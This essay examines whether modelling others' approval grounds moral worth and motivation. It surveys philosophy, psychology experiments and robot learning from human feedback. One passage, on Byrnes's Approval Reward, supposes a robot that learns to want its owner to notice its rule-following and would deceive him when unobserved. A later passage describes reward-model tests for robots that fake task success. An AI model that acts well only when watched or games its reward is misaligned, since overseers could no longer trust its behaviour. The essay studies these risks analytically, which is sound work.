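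A parallel argument works against a simple version of the constitutive claim. If the social worker's approval is what makes it right to tell Ana, then Nora, who acts to get that approval, is moved by what makes her act right. It would follow that she deserves full credit, while a carer who tells Ana because the money is Ana's deserves none. Hardly anyone would accept this. A defender can reply, as ideal observer theorists do, that approval only explains why Ana's ownership counts as a reason. This rescues the theory, but it implies that people who want to act well should usually think about Ana rather than approval.

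The rival view is that the agent must care about doing right as such. In *Moral Worth and Moral Knowledge* (2016), Paulina Sliwa argues that a morally worthy act comes from both a concern for doing what is right and the knowledge that the act is right. Nora fails this test too, because although she may know that she ought to tell Ana, that isn't why she does it.

Arpaly uses a case to show that wanting to do right isn't enough to earn credit. Ron is an extremist who thinks that killing people is generally fine but that killing fellow Jews is wrong. He wants to kill Tamara and refrains only because she is Jewish. Ron does the right thing because he believes it is right, but he deserves no credit for it. Sliwa can agree if a belief resting on such a mistake doesn't count as knowledge.

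Huckleberry Finn is the harder case for Sliwa. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck helps his friend Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is stealing from Jim's owner. He decides to turn Jim in, finds that he can't, and concludes that he is a bad boy. Arpaly thinks Huck has come to see Jim as a person like himself, without ever putting it into words, and so deserves credit because he acts for the reason that makes helping right. Huck's "conscience" is something like an approval model of the town he grew up in. It accurately predicts how the town would judge him, and he does well to act against it. Other readers think Huck is merely soft-hearted, which would make him a weaker counterexample.

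Most people have several motives at once. Nora may be fond of Ana as well as eager for admiration. Arpaly allows for this by holding that the deeper the concern behind a right act, the more credit the agent deserves. Her example of shallow concern is someone who gives to charity because the phone rings on a Sunday morning and her credit card happens to be close enough to the bed. If Nora would have told Ana the truth with nobody else listening, and even to her own disadvantage, her enjoyment of the social worker's admiration takes little away from the credit she deserves.

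### Approval as advice

Paul wants to do right, and he uses the social worker's approval to find out what that is. On Sliwa's view, he can deserve full credit if the approval gives him knowledge of what is right. In an earlier article, Sliwa (2012) argued that relying on other people's word about morality is no more problematic than relying on it about anything else. Asking a sensible friend whether you owe an apology is like asking a local which bus to take.

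It still matters whom Paul asks. Since Ana's family have something to hide, he wouldn't gain knowledge from them even if they happened to tell him the truth.

*Moral Worth in Gettier Cases* argues that Sliwa is too strict in requiring knowledge. Two people text a moral question to a wise rabbi. The first gets the rabbi's answer. The second gets the same answer from a thief who has stolen the rabbi's phone and is right by chance. Only the first knows what is right, but it is hard to believe that the second deserves less credit for acting on the advice. The same goes for Paul if he sees the social worker nod and doesn't realise that she is nodding at something on the radio. His belief is true and he has good grounds for it, which seems to be enough.

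For Arpaly and Markovits, Paul's moral credit would depend on how the nod affects his reasons for acting. If he thinks only "she approves, so it must be right", he isn't responding to anything about Ana. But the nod may make him look again and notice that Ana has asked a direct question about her own money. If he then tells her for that reason, he earns the same credit as someone who noticed it unaided.

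It would be convenient to say that both motives earn credit, so that we could admire Paul for trusting the social worker and Huck for defying his town. Arpaly's later paper argues that we can't:

1. Nobody is to blame for acting purely from a motive that gives right acts moral worth.
2. People sometimes do wrong purely because they want to do right and have made an honest moral mistake.
3. So if wanting to do right gives acts moral worth, an honest belief that a wrong act is right excuses people from blame.
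4. If it does, then an honest belief that a right act is wrong should cancel their credit.
5. Huck honestly believes that helping Jim is wrong.
6. So if wanting to do right gives acts moral worth, Huck deserves no credit.

The fourth step is the most doubtful. Arpaly supports it with the example of Eve, who gives Sasha vitamins she believes are poison, because she enjoys watching him swallow purple pills. Eve clearly deserves no credit for helping him. But unlike Huck, she never had a good motive, so her case may not show that a false belief is enough to cancel the credit for one.

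### Wanting to deserve it

Edith has what Adam Smith called the love of praiseworthiness. On Sliwa's view she does well, because nobody deserves praise for an act that isn't right. If Edith wants to deserve praise, she has to care whether telling Ana is right and know that it is.

On Arpaly's view, Edith deserves credit for telling Ana only if she does it for the reasons that make it right, such as Ana's claim to know about her own money. If her only motive is to deserve credit, she doesn't deserve any. So she can't satisfy a desire to be praiseworthy unless she also cares about Ana.

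Arpaly finds a warning in Flaubert's Madame Bovary, who takes up good works after an affair ends badly. She sews clothes for the poor and feeds tramps in her kitchen, but loses interest in orphans when her next lover arrives. Arpaly suggests Bovary was in love with the romance of morality. A carer like her might tell Ana the truth beautifully but not stay to comfort her.

That is no reason for Edith to give up her ambition. Arpaly says a serious effort to become a better person is praiseworthy in itself. Edith's wish to deserve approval could lead her to ask, at the end of a shift, whether she has been listening to Ana or only performing. The wish does more good in prompting that reflection than as her reason for answering Ana's question.

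### Machines and the right reasons

The robot in Ana's house may tell her the truth because its approval model scores the true answer highest. Some philosophers think no machine could act for a better reason than this, however well it behaved.

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued for this conclusion in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). Their subject was weapons that choose their own targets. Part of their argument runs roughly as follows:

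1. People who make grave decisions, such as whom to kill in a war, should make them for the right reasons.
2. To act for a reason, an agent must have beliefs and desires, or must be able to take a fact *as* a reason.
3. Machines can do neither.
4. So a machine's decisions would be morally deficient in one respect, even if they matched those of the best human soldier.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise. Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, takes Purves and colleagues to hold that acting for the right reasons requires consciousness. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, replies that a machine could in principle respond to moral reasons without being conscious. One argument for this is that people competently treat others as moral agents without knowing whether they are conscious. Critics answer that we do know other humans are conscious, and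 that a condition can be real even if it is hard to check. Gudmunsen therefore limits the argument to non-humans, which makes it less persuasive because we have far less practice in judging which non-humans are moral agents.

The step from people to machines is also open to doubt. A landmine has no reasons for what it does, so we criticise the people who laid it. If a machine can't act for reasons, perhaps we should likewise examine the reasons of whoever switched it on. A defender of the argument could answer that an autonomous weapon, unlike a mine, replaces a soldier's judgment about whom to kill, so nobody makes the particular decision for a good reason.

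Gudmunsen has a different reason for denying that today's machines are moral agents. A machine may respond to moral reasons only by relying on somebody else's moral judgment, and an agent that depends on that judgment isn't responsible for what it does. This reason applies to a robot that follows an approval model. Such a robot is like Paul, except that Paul could start to doubt the social worker.

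### When the appearance is convincing

Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, took a more relaxed view in *Moral Appearances* (2010), concluding that robots which learned to give a convincing appearance of emotion, and of being fully moral, might be good enough to join our moral life. If full morality requires emotions, a robot that merely followed rules would resemble a psychopath, because robots have no emotions. But we never observe other people's emotions directly. We rely on how they look and behave, and human morality works on that basis. Gogoshin describes a 2009 paper in which Coeckelbergh argues similarly that, because we ascribe responsibility to one another based on appearances, we should do the same with robots.

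The weak point in Coeckelbergh's argument is the step from "we have only appearances to go on" to "appearances are enough". A man who comforts a weeping friend goes by the tears, but he cares about the grief, and he will feel cheated if he learns that the friend was acting. Glaucon's perfectly unjust man appears to be the most moral person in the city. Coeckelbergh could reply that we would unmask him only through further appearances, such as a witness or a bloodstained shirt. That is true, but we look for them because we think there is something to find out. With a robot, we can also examine how it was built.

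van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, object to the word "moral" itself. They say that it invites users to believe that a robot may care for them, which might help sales but draws people into a one-sided and deceptive relationship. The worry is particularly serious for someone like Ana, who may not remember from one day to the next what the robot is.

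### Sensitive to praise and blame

Gogoshin starts from the practices of praising, blaming and resenting. The British philosopher P. F. Strawson had argued that being a responsible agent is a matter of being a fitting target of these practices. Her argument adds three steps:

1. The practices respond almost entirely to behaviour, and all they require of people is that they feel the pleasure of approval and the sting of disapproval.
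2. So a responsible agent is one that can reliably behave as moral norms demand.
3. A robot might be able to do that, and such a robot would be a responsible agent and a member of the moral community.

Gogoshin gives several reasons for the first step. We rarely ask people why they did something good, so we praise even a man who helps only because bystanders are watching. When we do ask, people often invent their reasons afterwards. Blame also works by adding a reason that isn't the moral one. If a man breaks his promise to help a friend move house because he wants to watch the end of a match, the promise was already a reason to turn up, even if the friend had never found out. The friend's resentment gives him another, painful reason not to do it again. Gogoshin describes this as people "programming one another".

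If Gogoshin is right, Nora is a normal product of the system. Gogoshin even thinks that praise and blame can get in the way of better motives, because someone who is afraid of embarrassment may stop thinking about what makes an act right. A robot could skip this stage, because it wouldn't need to feel praise or blame as long as its design made it follow the norms.

The first step is the questionable one, because people do care about motives. They stop being grateful when they learn that a kind visitor was after the inheritance, and they forgive a man who missed the move because his daughter was in hospital. David Shoemaker, whose account Gogoshin discusses, holds that our practices respond to an agent's character, regard for others and judgment. She replies that this overestimates what we can detect through those practices. But the moral standard doesn't depend on what we can detect, just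 as a teacher who can't catch every cheat still wants her pupils to do their own work.

Gogoshin doesn't claim that rule-following robots would be morally autonomous, which for her means acting directly on moral reasons, or that they would have the rights of beings that can feel. She also concedes that they couldn't feel guilty or receive forgiveness, so blaming them would leave the injured person with nothing. She proposes institutions that would make amends on a robot's behalf, and points out that we need such institutions anyway for people who can't answer for what they have done. She adds that anyone who dislikes her conclusion can require more of members of the moral community than responsibility, such as the capacity to feel.

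Her account suggests an answer to Glaucon. She notes that conditioned behaviour continues after the rewards stop, so a shepherd whose parents had praised him for honesty as a child might put on the ring and still leave the king's gold alone. On Arpaly's view, though, if only habit held him back, he would deserve no more credit than a soldier who stands his ground only because he was drilled to.

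## How much of human morality depends on modelling approval?

The motivational claim, that caring about approval is what moves people to act rightly, is partly psychological, so experiments can test it. A shepherd made invisible by the ring of Gyges may leave the king's gold alone out of an old habit of pleasing his parents, or because he doesn't want to rob anyone. Anyone who defends the claim has to explain how approval can move people before they have received it. Researchers have proposed at least three mechanisms, and disagree about whether people who conform are seeking approval at all.

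### Pride as a forecast

Sznycer, Xygalatas and colleagues (2018), in *Invariances in the architecture of pride across small-scale societies*, start from the lives of early foragers, who depended on their companions whenever they fell ill or found no food. Companions were more likely to help someone they valued, so it paid to do what they valued. Estrada (2018), in *The Value of Pride*, quotes one of the researchers, Leda Cosmides, who points out that people who find out only "after the fact what brings approval" have found out too late. On this theory, pride is a forecast. A forager uses it roughly as follows:

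1. She imagines an act, such as going after an animal that is hard to catch.
2. She estimates how highly the people around her would value it.
3. She feels a foretaste of pride in proportion to that estimate.
4. She adds this to what the act would bring her directly, such as the meat, and chooses the act with the highest total.

If the pleasure she feels when she expects approval is too weak, she misses easy chances to win friends. If it is too strong, she wears herself out for little thanks. Unlike the robot in Ana's house, she doesn't maximise approval alone. A person who did would soon neglect other needs, such as food.

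The researchers tested the theory on 567 adults in ten small communities. They wrote ten short descriptions, such as "He has many skills" and "He is generous with others". In each community, one group rated how positively they would view a person who fitted each description, and a different group rated how proud they would feel if it fitted them. The researchers averaged each group's ratings for each description and calculated the correlation between the two sets of averages. A correlation of 1 would mean the averages rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

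| Community | Livelihood | Participants | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enugu, Nigeria | Subsistence farming | 80 | 0.92 |
| Bosawás Reserve, Nicaragua | Foraging, horticulture | 46 | 0.88 |
| Drâa-Tafilalet, Morocco | Subsistence farming | 75 | 0.87 |
| La Gaulette, Mauritius | Fishing, farming, services | 80 | 0.87 |
| Le Morne, Mauritius | Fishing, farming, wage labour | 80 | 0.79 |
| Cotopaxi, Ecuador | Farming, herding | 34 | 0.64 |
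| Fishing communities, Japan | Fishing, farming, wage labour | 52 | 0.48 |
| Shaanxi and Henan, China | Farming | 41 | 0.42 |
| Farming communities, Japan | Farming, wage labour | 50 | 0.36 |
| Tuva, Russia | Seminomadic herding | 29 | 0.36 |

The correlation between pride and the values of people in the same community averages 0.66. Each correlation is based on only ten descriptions, and the lowest four are not statistically significant. Pride also matched the values of people in the other communities, but more loosely, at 0.29 on average. Pride in the Bosawás Reserve correlated strongly with the values of Tuvan herders (0.87), whereas pride among the Japanese farmers correlated negatively with the values of people in Enugu (−0.62).

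Other studies found closer matches. *Cross cultural regularities in the cognitive architecture of pride* covered 2,085 people in 16 countries and reports an average correlation of 0.82 with audiences at home and 0.75 with audiences abroad. In *Do pride and shame track the evaluative psychology of audiences?*, Cohen, Chun and Sznycer (2020) registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance, repeated the study with 81 students in Hawaii, and found a correlation of 0.90. They also replicated a similar finding that shame rises with how badly others would think of the person.

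These correlations, though strong, don't show that anybody was predicting approval. A woman who values generosity will admire it in her neighbour and be proud of it in herself, without wondering what the neighbour admires. If most people in a community have the same values, the two groups' ratings will match anyway. The close match with foreign audiences, whom the participants never had to please, fits this explanation at least as well. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need cases in which people's own values differ from what they think others value.

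Pride isn't specific to moral acts, either. The Hawaiian students valued generosity (6.4 out of 7) well above winning a marathon (5.4), but they expected to be about equally proud of each. They also expected to feel some pride, 3.8 out of 7, in knocking out an opponent "with punch after punch" in front of everybody. Sznycer told Estrada that people are proud of their aggressive abilities as well as of the good they can do.

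People can also feel shame when they have done nothing wrong. In *The True Trigger of Shame* (2018), Robertson, Sznycer and colleagues had people play a game where each could contribute money to a common pot. The researchers then told some players, chosen at random, that the others no longer wanted to play with them. Those players felt more shame, even those who had contributed the most. If shame responds to what others think, whether or not they are right, people will sometimes feel ashamed of behaving well.

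### Staying predictable

Much everyday conformity earns no admiration. People stifle a cough in a quiet hallway, or sit through a lecture needing the toilet, and expect no thanks for it. Theriault, Young and Barrett (2021), in *The sense of should*, argue that such people want to meet others' expectations and needn't want their good opinion. They explain this with two characters, Amelia and Bob:

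1. Amelia's brain constantly predicts what will happen next, and processing a wrong prediction uses energy.
2. Bob is part of her surroundings, and he predicts her behaviour just as she predicts his.
3. If she does something he didn't expect, he revises his picture of her and may start to behave differently.
4. She then finds him harder to predict, so she makes more errors herself.

Amelia's error is proportional to |*b* − *p*|, where *b* is what she does and *p* is what Bob expected her to do. She can keep her errors small by doing what he expects. With experience, she becomes uneasy just thinking about surprising people, and this unease is the *sense of should*. Bob doesn't have to punish her or even mind what she did.

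Theriault and colleagues don't think that people should always conform. Surprises teach people things, and someone who never defied an expectation would become a doormat. They also separate the sense of should from two other motives:

- *Reputation-seeking* is acting to get praise or avoid blame.
- *Moral obligation* is acting on a value of one's own, even when this defies what others expect.

Suppose Ana asks about her savings while a carer is in the room, and the family expects the carer to play along with a lie. The carer's wish for a good reputation with the family and her sense of should both push her towards the lie. Only moral obligation pushes her towards the truth, and the model isn't meant to explain that. Theriault and colleagues open their paper with Adam Smith's remark that people want to deserve approval as well as get it. But deserving approval may require surprising everyone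 in the room, so the desire to deserve it seems closer to moral obligation than to the sense of should.

Expecting something is also different from approving of it. Bob may expect Amelia to be late, because she always is, and be delighted when she turns up on time. Under the formula, she is still worse off in one respect for being on time. If he expects her to cheat him, the formula gives her a slight reason to cheat. The sense of should could therefore sustain a bad practice as easily as a good one, including a practice nobody likes.

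The evidence for the model is indirect. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, so saving some of it would be useful. In one experiment, giving rats a warning signal before each electric shock halved the number and size of their ulcers, even though they couldn't escape the shocks. This suggests unpredictability is itself harmful. But Theriault and colleagues say that nobody knows the exact relation between prediction errors and energy, and that mental tasks raise the brain's energy use only slightly. It remains to be shown that disappointing Bob would use enough of Amelia's energy to explain why she stifles her cough.

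### An audience in the head

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a mechanism that could keep working when no one is there. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien* (2025), he calls it *Approval Reward*. By a reward he means a signal in the brain that makes an act or thought more attractive, as the taste of food does for a hungry person. It would work something like this:

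1. A boy is talking to an older friend he admires. When the friend looks pleased with him, the boy's brain produces a reward, and when the friend looks displeased, it produces the opposite.
2. The boy comes to want to do things that please the friend.
3. Soon he gets a fainter reward from merely imagining that the friend is pleased.
4. He can now feel proud of what he does when he is alone.

Byrnes thinks most people imagine whether others would approve of them, probably thousands of times a day and usually without noticing. They are selective about whose approval they imagine. For example, thirteen-year-olds copy what seventeen-year-olds admire and ignore what forty-year-olds admire.

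Byrnes uses the idea to explain how people stick to long plans. In his view, someone who saves for three months to buy a car is already enjoying a reward before she gets the car, because she is proud of her self-control and can imagine her friends being impressed by it.

He contrasts this with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button whenever he notices it following the rules. Byrnes thinks the robot would learn to want its owner to notice it following the rules, rather than become proud of following them, and would be ready to deceive him. It gains nothing by following a rule unseen, because its reward depends on what the owner sees, whereas the boy's reward depends on his own thoughts, which he can't easily hide from himself. If the robot had Gyges's ring, it would take the gold. The boy would at least feel uneasy, though Byrnes allows that the unease might be slight.

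All of this is a hypothesis. Byrnes attributes Approval Reward to a few small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, but nobody has identified them. He developed the idea in online essays, without running experiments.

A commenter on the proposal doubted that Approval Reward could explain why people punish norm-breakers. Scolding a liar is a good way to look honest if everyone already knows that honest people scold liars, but it would impress no one in a society where nobody had done it before, so the practice could never begin. Byrnes answered that it could begin with ordinary anger. From everyday quarrels, such as two sisters fighting over whether their parents will buy pizza or sushi, everyone learns that people get angry about things they dislike. After that, a girl can impress an honest friend by getting angry at a liar. The commenter found this plausible but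 wanted to know more about how people come to treat one another as friends or enemies. If Byrnes's answer is right, approval can spread and maintain norms, but some other motive is needed to start them.

Another reader described caring intensely about other people's opinions while feeling almost no guilt or concern for anyone. Byrnes suggested that she might feel guilt without noticing it, or might have learned to suppress painful feelings. Either is possible, and one person's account of herself can't refute a theory. But if the theory can explain both people who feel guilty and people who don't, it will be hard to test.

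### Giving when nobody is watching

The simplest way to test the motivational claim is to remove the audience. *Insensitivity to social reputation in autism* (Izuma, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2011) compared ten autistic adults with eleven others. According to The Transmitter's *Peer pressure*, everyone received $45, and a computer made 50 requests for donations to UNICEF. A request might cost the participant $4 and give the charity $16, or cost $16 and give only $4. Participants knew that the computer would pick one of their answers at random and they would have to honour it.

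In another round, the researchers told participants that because of a computer error, somebody would watch and record their choices. The non-autistic participants accepted more requests, but the autistic participants didn't and, if anything, gave a little less. The autistic participants had noticed the observer, because both groups became faster at an unrelated attention test when somebody watched.

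The autistic participants gave only slightly less than the others overall, so a wish to impress the observer can't explain most of their generosity. The other participants gave more when they were watched, but they also gave when they were alone, so that wish can't explain most of their generosity either.

*Reputation management* (2013) reports a larger version of the experiment, with 19 autistic and 20 non-autistic adults. Again, the autistic adults gave no more to charity when somebody watched. But some participants learned that the observer would receive part of what they gave and could later repay them. Both groups then gave the observer more when he was watching. The increase was smaller among the autistic adults, but they could evidently manage their reputations when they had something to gain.

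The results for children are less clear. In *Reputation Management in Children on the Autism Spectrum*, being watched had no effect on the typical children and a negative effect on the autistic children. Autistic people also differ a good deal from one another. *Audience effects*, a review of such research, notes that about 30 per cent of autistic people also have social anxiety disorder, which tends to make people more sensitive to an audience.

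In *Right Temporoparietal Junction Underlies Avoidance of Moral Transgression in Autism Spectrum Disorder*, Hu, Pereira and colleagues tempted 20 autistic and 28 non-autistic young people in Brazil with small sums, worth at most about $1.60, on condition that money also went to an organisation that exterminates street animals. In other trials, participants could give up their own money to help a children's charity. They made half of their choices in private and half in front of a witness.

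The autistic participants refused the tainted money more often. The difference was clear in private but not statistically significant in public, partly because the others refused slightly more often when someone was watching. Hu and colleagues describe the autistic participants as "more inflexible" in following a moral rule. That may be so, but one could also say that they declined to be paid for killing dogs, whoever was looking. (The witness did not reliably increase donations to the children's charity in either group, so this part of the study doesn't repeat what Izuma and colleagues found in non-autistic adults.)

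These studies don't establish that autistic people are generally more moral. *Reduced social preferences in autism* found that autistic people donated disproportionately little to charities that help people, compared with other kinds of charity. Hartman and Hartman (2024), in *An ethical advantage of autistic employees in the workplace*, found that 33 autistic employees were less inclined than 34 others to excuse wrongdoing, for instance because everyone's friends do it too. But the autistic employees were on average almost fourteen years older, and the survey only measured what people said they would do.

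These experiments are evidence that people can act decently without responding much to the person watching them. They don't test Byrnes's proposal, because someone who donates alone may still be imagining another person's admiration. To test it, researchers would have to remove the imagined audience as well, and no one knows how to do that.

### Knowing what others condemn

People with psychopathy, a personality disorder marked by callousness and a lack of remorse, often know how to charm others. If they also know what others would condemn, predicting disapproval isn't enough to make someone behave well.

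The psychologist James Blair asked ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in secure hospitals the kind of questions Turiel had asked children about hair-pulling and talking in class. In *A Cognitive Developmental Approach to Morality* (1995), he reported that the psychopaths didn't distinguish properly between moral and conventional rules. They said that even talking in class would be wrong if the teacher allowed it, whereas Blair had expected them to treat harming people as only a breach of convention. He suspected that they wanted to show the staff how much they had reformed. If he was right, they could model what the staff would approve of, but went too far in trying to win that approval.

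In *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) tried to remove prisoners' incentive to condemn everything. They gave 109 prisoners a list of acts, told them how many of the acts other people considered wrong even without a rule against them, and asked them to identify those acts. Prisoners with higher overall psychopathy scores did about as well as the rest, although those with the most marked emotional deficits did somewhat worse. A 2018 meta-analysis by Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld found only small links between psychopathy and unusual moral judgment.

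Many psychopaths seem to know roughly what others condemn and do it anyway. This is compatible with the motivational claim, which is about *caring* what others think. Byrnes suspects that psychopaths get little or no Approval Reward. But they also seem to care unusually little about other people's suffering, which Blair thought was the root of the problem. A man who robs a pensioner may not care what the neighbours would say, may not care about the pensioner, or both. If the two kinds of indifference usually occur together, we can't tell from studies of psychopathy which matters more.

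### A coin and a mirror

The American psychologist Daniel Batson studied people who care about looking good. For *In a Very Different Voice* (1997), he and his colleagues let students divide two tasks between themselves and another participant. One task offered raffle tickets for correct answers, and the other was dull and offered nothing. The students were told that the other participant, who didn't actually exist, would think chance had decided.

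In one experiment, researchers told twenty students that most people considered a coin toss the fairest way to assign the tasks, and left each of them alone with a coin. Ten tossed it, and nine of those ten gave themselves the better task. If all ten had tossed honestly, nine or more would have got the better task only about once in a hundred experiments. Some of them must have ignored the result, tossed again, or decided afterwards what heads had meant.

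Batson called this *moral hypocrisy*, the wish to appear moral without making the sacrifices that being moral requires. Nobody was watching the students toss the coin, so they probably wanted to appear moral to themselves. Those who took the better task after a toss rated their choice as more moral than those who took it without one. Tossing the coin seems to have been enough to win the approval of the inner spectator that Smith described.

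In a follow-up study, *Moral Hypocrisy* (1999), some students faced a mirror. Half of those who tossed the coin in front of it gave the other person the better task, as one would expect from a fair coin. Both studies were small, but they suggest that an imagined audience makes people fairer when they can't ignore it, and that people can usually ignore it.

### Misjudging the audience

People who try to win approval can still be wrong about what others approve of. In *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus* (1993), Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked Princeton students how comfortable they were with drinking on campus, and how comfortable they thought the average student was. On a scale from 1 to 11, they rated themselves at about 5.3 and the average student at about 7. This is an example of *pluralistic ignorance*, in which people wrongly believe that most others accept something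 more readily than they do. Over the following months, the men's own attitudes moved towards the norm they had imagined, while the women's did not.

Bystanders at an accident can make a similar mistake. Hartman and Hartman explain that bystanders look at one another's reactions to judge whether anyone needs help. If everyone is trying to look calm while finding out, they may all conclude that nobody needs help.

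Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott describe a case with larger consequences in *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020). They questioned about 500 married men in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, where a wife usually needed her husband's agreement to take a job. In private, 87 per cent thought women should be free to work outside the home, but most underestimated how many of the other men in the room agreed. The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure. Of those men, 32 per cent signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23 per cent of the rest. Some months later, about 6 per cent of the wives in the informed group had interviewed for a job, compared with about 1 per cent of the others.

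This experiment provides evidence, missing from the pride studies, that forecasts of approval change what people do. The men's own values differed from what they thought others valued, and some of them acted differently once their forecast was corrected. The mistaken forecast had been leading some men away from what they themselves thought was right.

### Doing without it

Modelling approval is clearly not enough to make people act morally. The husbands in Riyadh had a poor model, the students with the coin satisfied theirs too easily, and many psychopaths have a good one but use it mainly to get what they want. Even someone with an accurate model and a sincere wish for approval will act cruelly if their audience is cruel.

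Modelling approval probably isn't necessary for every moral act. People give money and refuse bribes with nobody watching, and the obvious explanation is that some of them care about the people or animals affected. Byrnes could reply that they are enjoying imagined approval without noticing it. But nobody can yet measure imagined approval, and the kind acts themselves aren't enough evidence that it motivates all of them. It is more likely that approval is one motive among several and matters most when the others are weak.

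It is much harder to tell whether anyone could *become* moral without modelling approval. All the participants in these studies, autistic or not, grew up among people who praised and scolded them, so the experiments can't show what they would have been like otherwise. A child who didn't care what anybody thought could still learn from a playmate's tears that hitting hurts. It is harder to see how he would learn to pay his bus fare or to keep a promise to someone who has died, because the harm there is spread across many people or impossible to see, and other people's disapproval is often the first sign that anything is wrong.

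## How does a robot learn from people's reactions?

A boy who skips his bus fare may learn from the driver's scowl that he has done something wrong. Engineers have tried to let robots learn in a similar way, because most people can't program a robot but can tell when it is doing badly. The robot has to turn a reaction into a number, work out which of its actions prompted the reaction, and change its behaviour. Some methods need a person to train the robot deliberately, for instance by pressing buttons. Others use reactions people have anyway, such as a wince when the robot drops a plate.

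### Approval by keyboard

Knox and Stone introduced a method called TAMER in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009). A trainer watches a program play a game and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The program uses these key presses to build an approval model, which predicts the feedback for each act *a* in a situation *s*, and it takes the act with the highest prediction. Whenever the trainer presses a key, the program subtracts the predicted feedback from the actual feedback and uses this error to correct the model. In the simplest case, the new prediction is the old one plus a small fraction of the error.

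Suppose the program predicts +2 for dropping a Tetris piece on the left, and the trainer gives −1. The error is −3, and if the program corrects a tenth of it, the prediction falls to 1.7. If the trainer presses nothing, the model doesn't change, because she may be satisfied or may have stopped paying attention.

Most programs that learn from rewards try to maximise their total reward over the long term. TAMER considers only the next reaction. Knox and Stone reasoned that a trainer who dislikes a move because it will cause trouble ten pieces later has already looked ahead. This makes learning fast, but it limits the program to the trainer's foresight.

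Nine people trained Tetris programs, and nineteen trained a program to drive a simulated car out of a valley. By the third game of Tetris, TAMER was clearing about 66 lines per game, while the four other methods Knox and Stone listed had reached five at most. Two of those methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. Most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the program further.

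According to Knox and Stone, the trainer alone defines the program's best behaviour. If she rewards it for stacking pieces in a tower, then that is its best behaviour. So the designers made something like the constitutive claim true inside the program. But they assessed the program by counting cleared lines, a score it never used, and not by how pleased its trainers were. By that standard, the trainers' approval was only evidence of good play, and its quality varied. In the car task, the programs with the five worst trainers did somewhat worse than a well-tuned program that had learned without a trainer.

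### Praise for doing better

Knox and Stone suspected that trainers expect more as a program improves. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this by asking people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. Participants learned that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and watched it behave accordingly for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same "alright" route, which avoided the green squares but wasn't the shortest.

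Participants rated each step on a slider from −50 to 50, with punishments such as a mild electric shock and rewards such as treats. For the identical first step of the third round, a dog that had been bad received about +10 on average, one that had been good received −11, and one that had been alright all along received −18.

MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that feedback resembles what engineers call the *advantage* of an act:

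*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)

Here *V* is how well things will go if the agent carries on as usual, and *Q* is how well they will go if it first does *a* and then carries on as usual. An act has a positive advantage if it is better than the agent's usual behaviour. This doesn't match the experiment perfectly. An alright dog that takes its usual route has an advantage of zero, but people punished it, perhaps because they had been trying for two rounds to make it improve.

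People treat one another in much the same way. If a boy who usually punches his sister only pinches her, their mother may praise him, even though pinching is wrong too. A machine that treated the mother's praise as a rating of the act itself would learn that pinching is good.

The method that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this finding, COACH, doesn't predict approval at all. It adjusts the robot's tendencies directly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) uses a simple version, in which the feedback *f* is 1, 0 or −1:

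new settings = old settings + step size × *f* × (the direction that makes the act more likely)

Praise makes the robot more likely to repeat an act, criticism makes it less likely to, and silence has no effect. Approval shapes the robot's habits, which it can then follow without estimating what anyone thinks.

MacGlashan and colleagues compared the two methods on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose a movement every 33 milliseconds. One of the researchers trained it with a games controller. With COACH, it learned five behaviours, such as following a pink ball, in under two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned only the three simplest and tended to forget them. In one test, the trainer taught the TAMER robot to stay still by giving many rewards in quick succession, and later gave it a single reward for staying still. Although this feedback was positive, it was less than the model predicted,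 so the prediction fell and the robot drove off.

Both methods are now dated and have newer versions. *Deep TAMER* (2017) extended TAMER to more complex situations. Nine people each spent 15 minutes training a program to play a bowling game, and every program ended up playing at least as well as its trainer. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH could end up with poor behaviour under three kinds of feedback that people are likely to give. They proposed a revised version and proved that it converges under all three.

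By 2026 a program often judged the robot's actions instead of a person. *Agentic Robotics* (2026) describes systems that use camera images to check whether a step has succeeded before the robot moves on. Other systems use a *reward model*, a program that scores a machine's behaviour and is usually trained on human judgments. Chatbot developers use reward models too. These programs can make the same mistakes as an inattentive person. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) therefore tests whether they give credit to a robot that makes wiping movements with nothing in its gripper, or presses a switch that doesn't flip.

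### Reading faces

People keep making facial expressions even after they tire of pressing buttons to give feedback. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) filmed 561 visitors to an Amsterdam science museum, aged 6 to 72, while they trained a program to play a Mario game. The program learned only from key presses, but the researchers told some visitors that it would also learn from their faces. Those visitors tended to exaggerate their expressions, which made it easier to predict from their faces which key they were pressing. So people who know that a machine is recording their faces may choose which expressions to show, and these don't always match what they feel.

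Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, wanted reactions that people weren't performing for the machine. They asked 17 people to watch a simulated taxi that gained 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The participants' pay depended on the taxi's earnings, so they had a reason to care. They knew that the researchers were recording their reactions, but not that a machine would learn from them.

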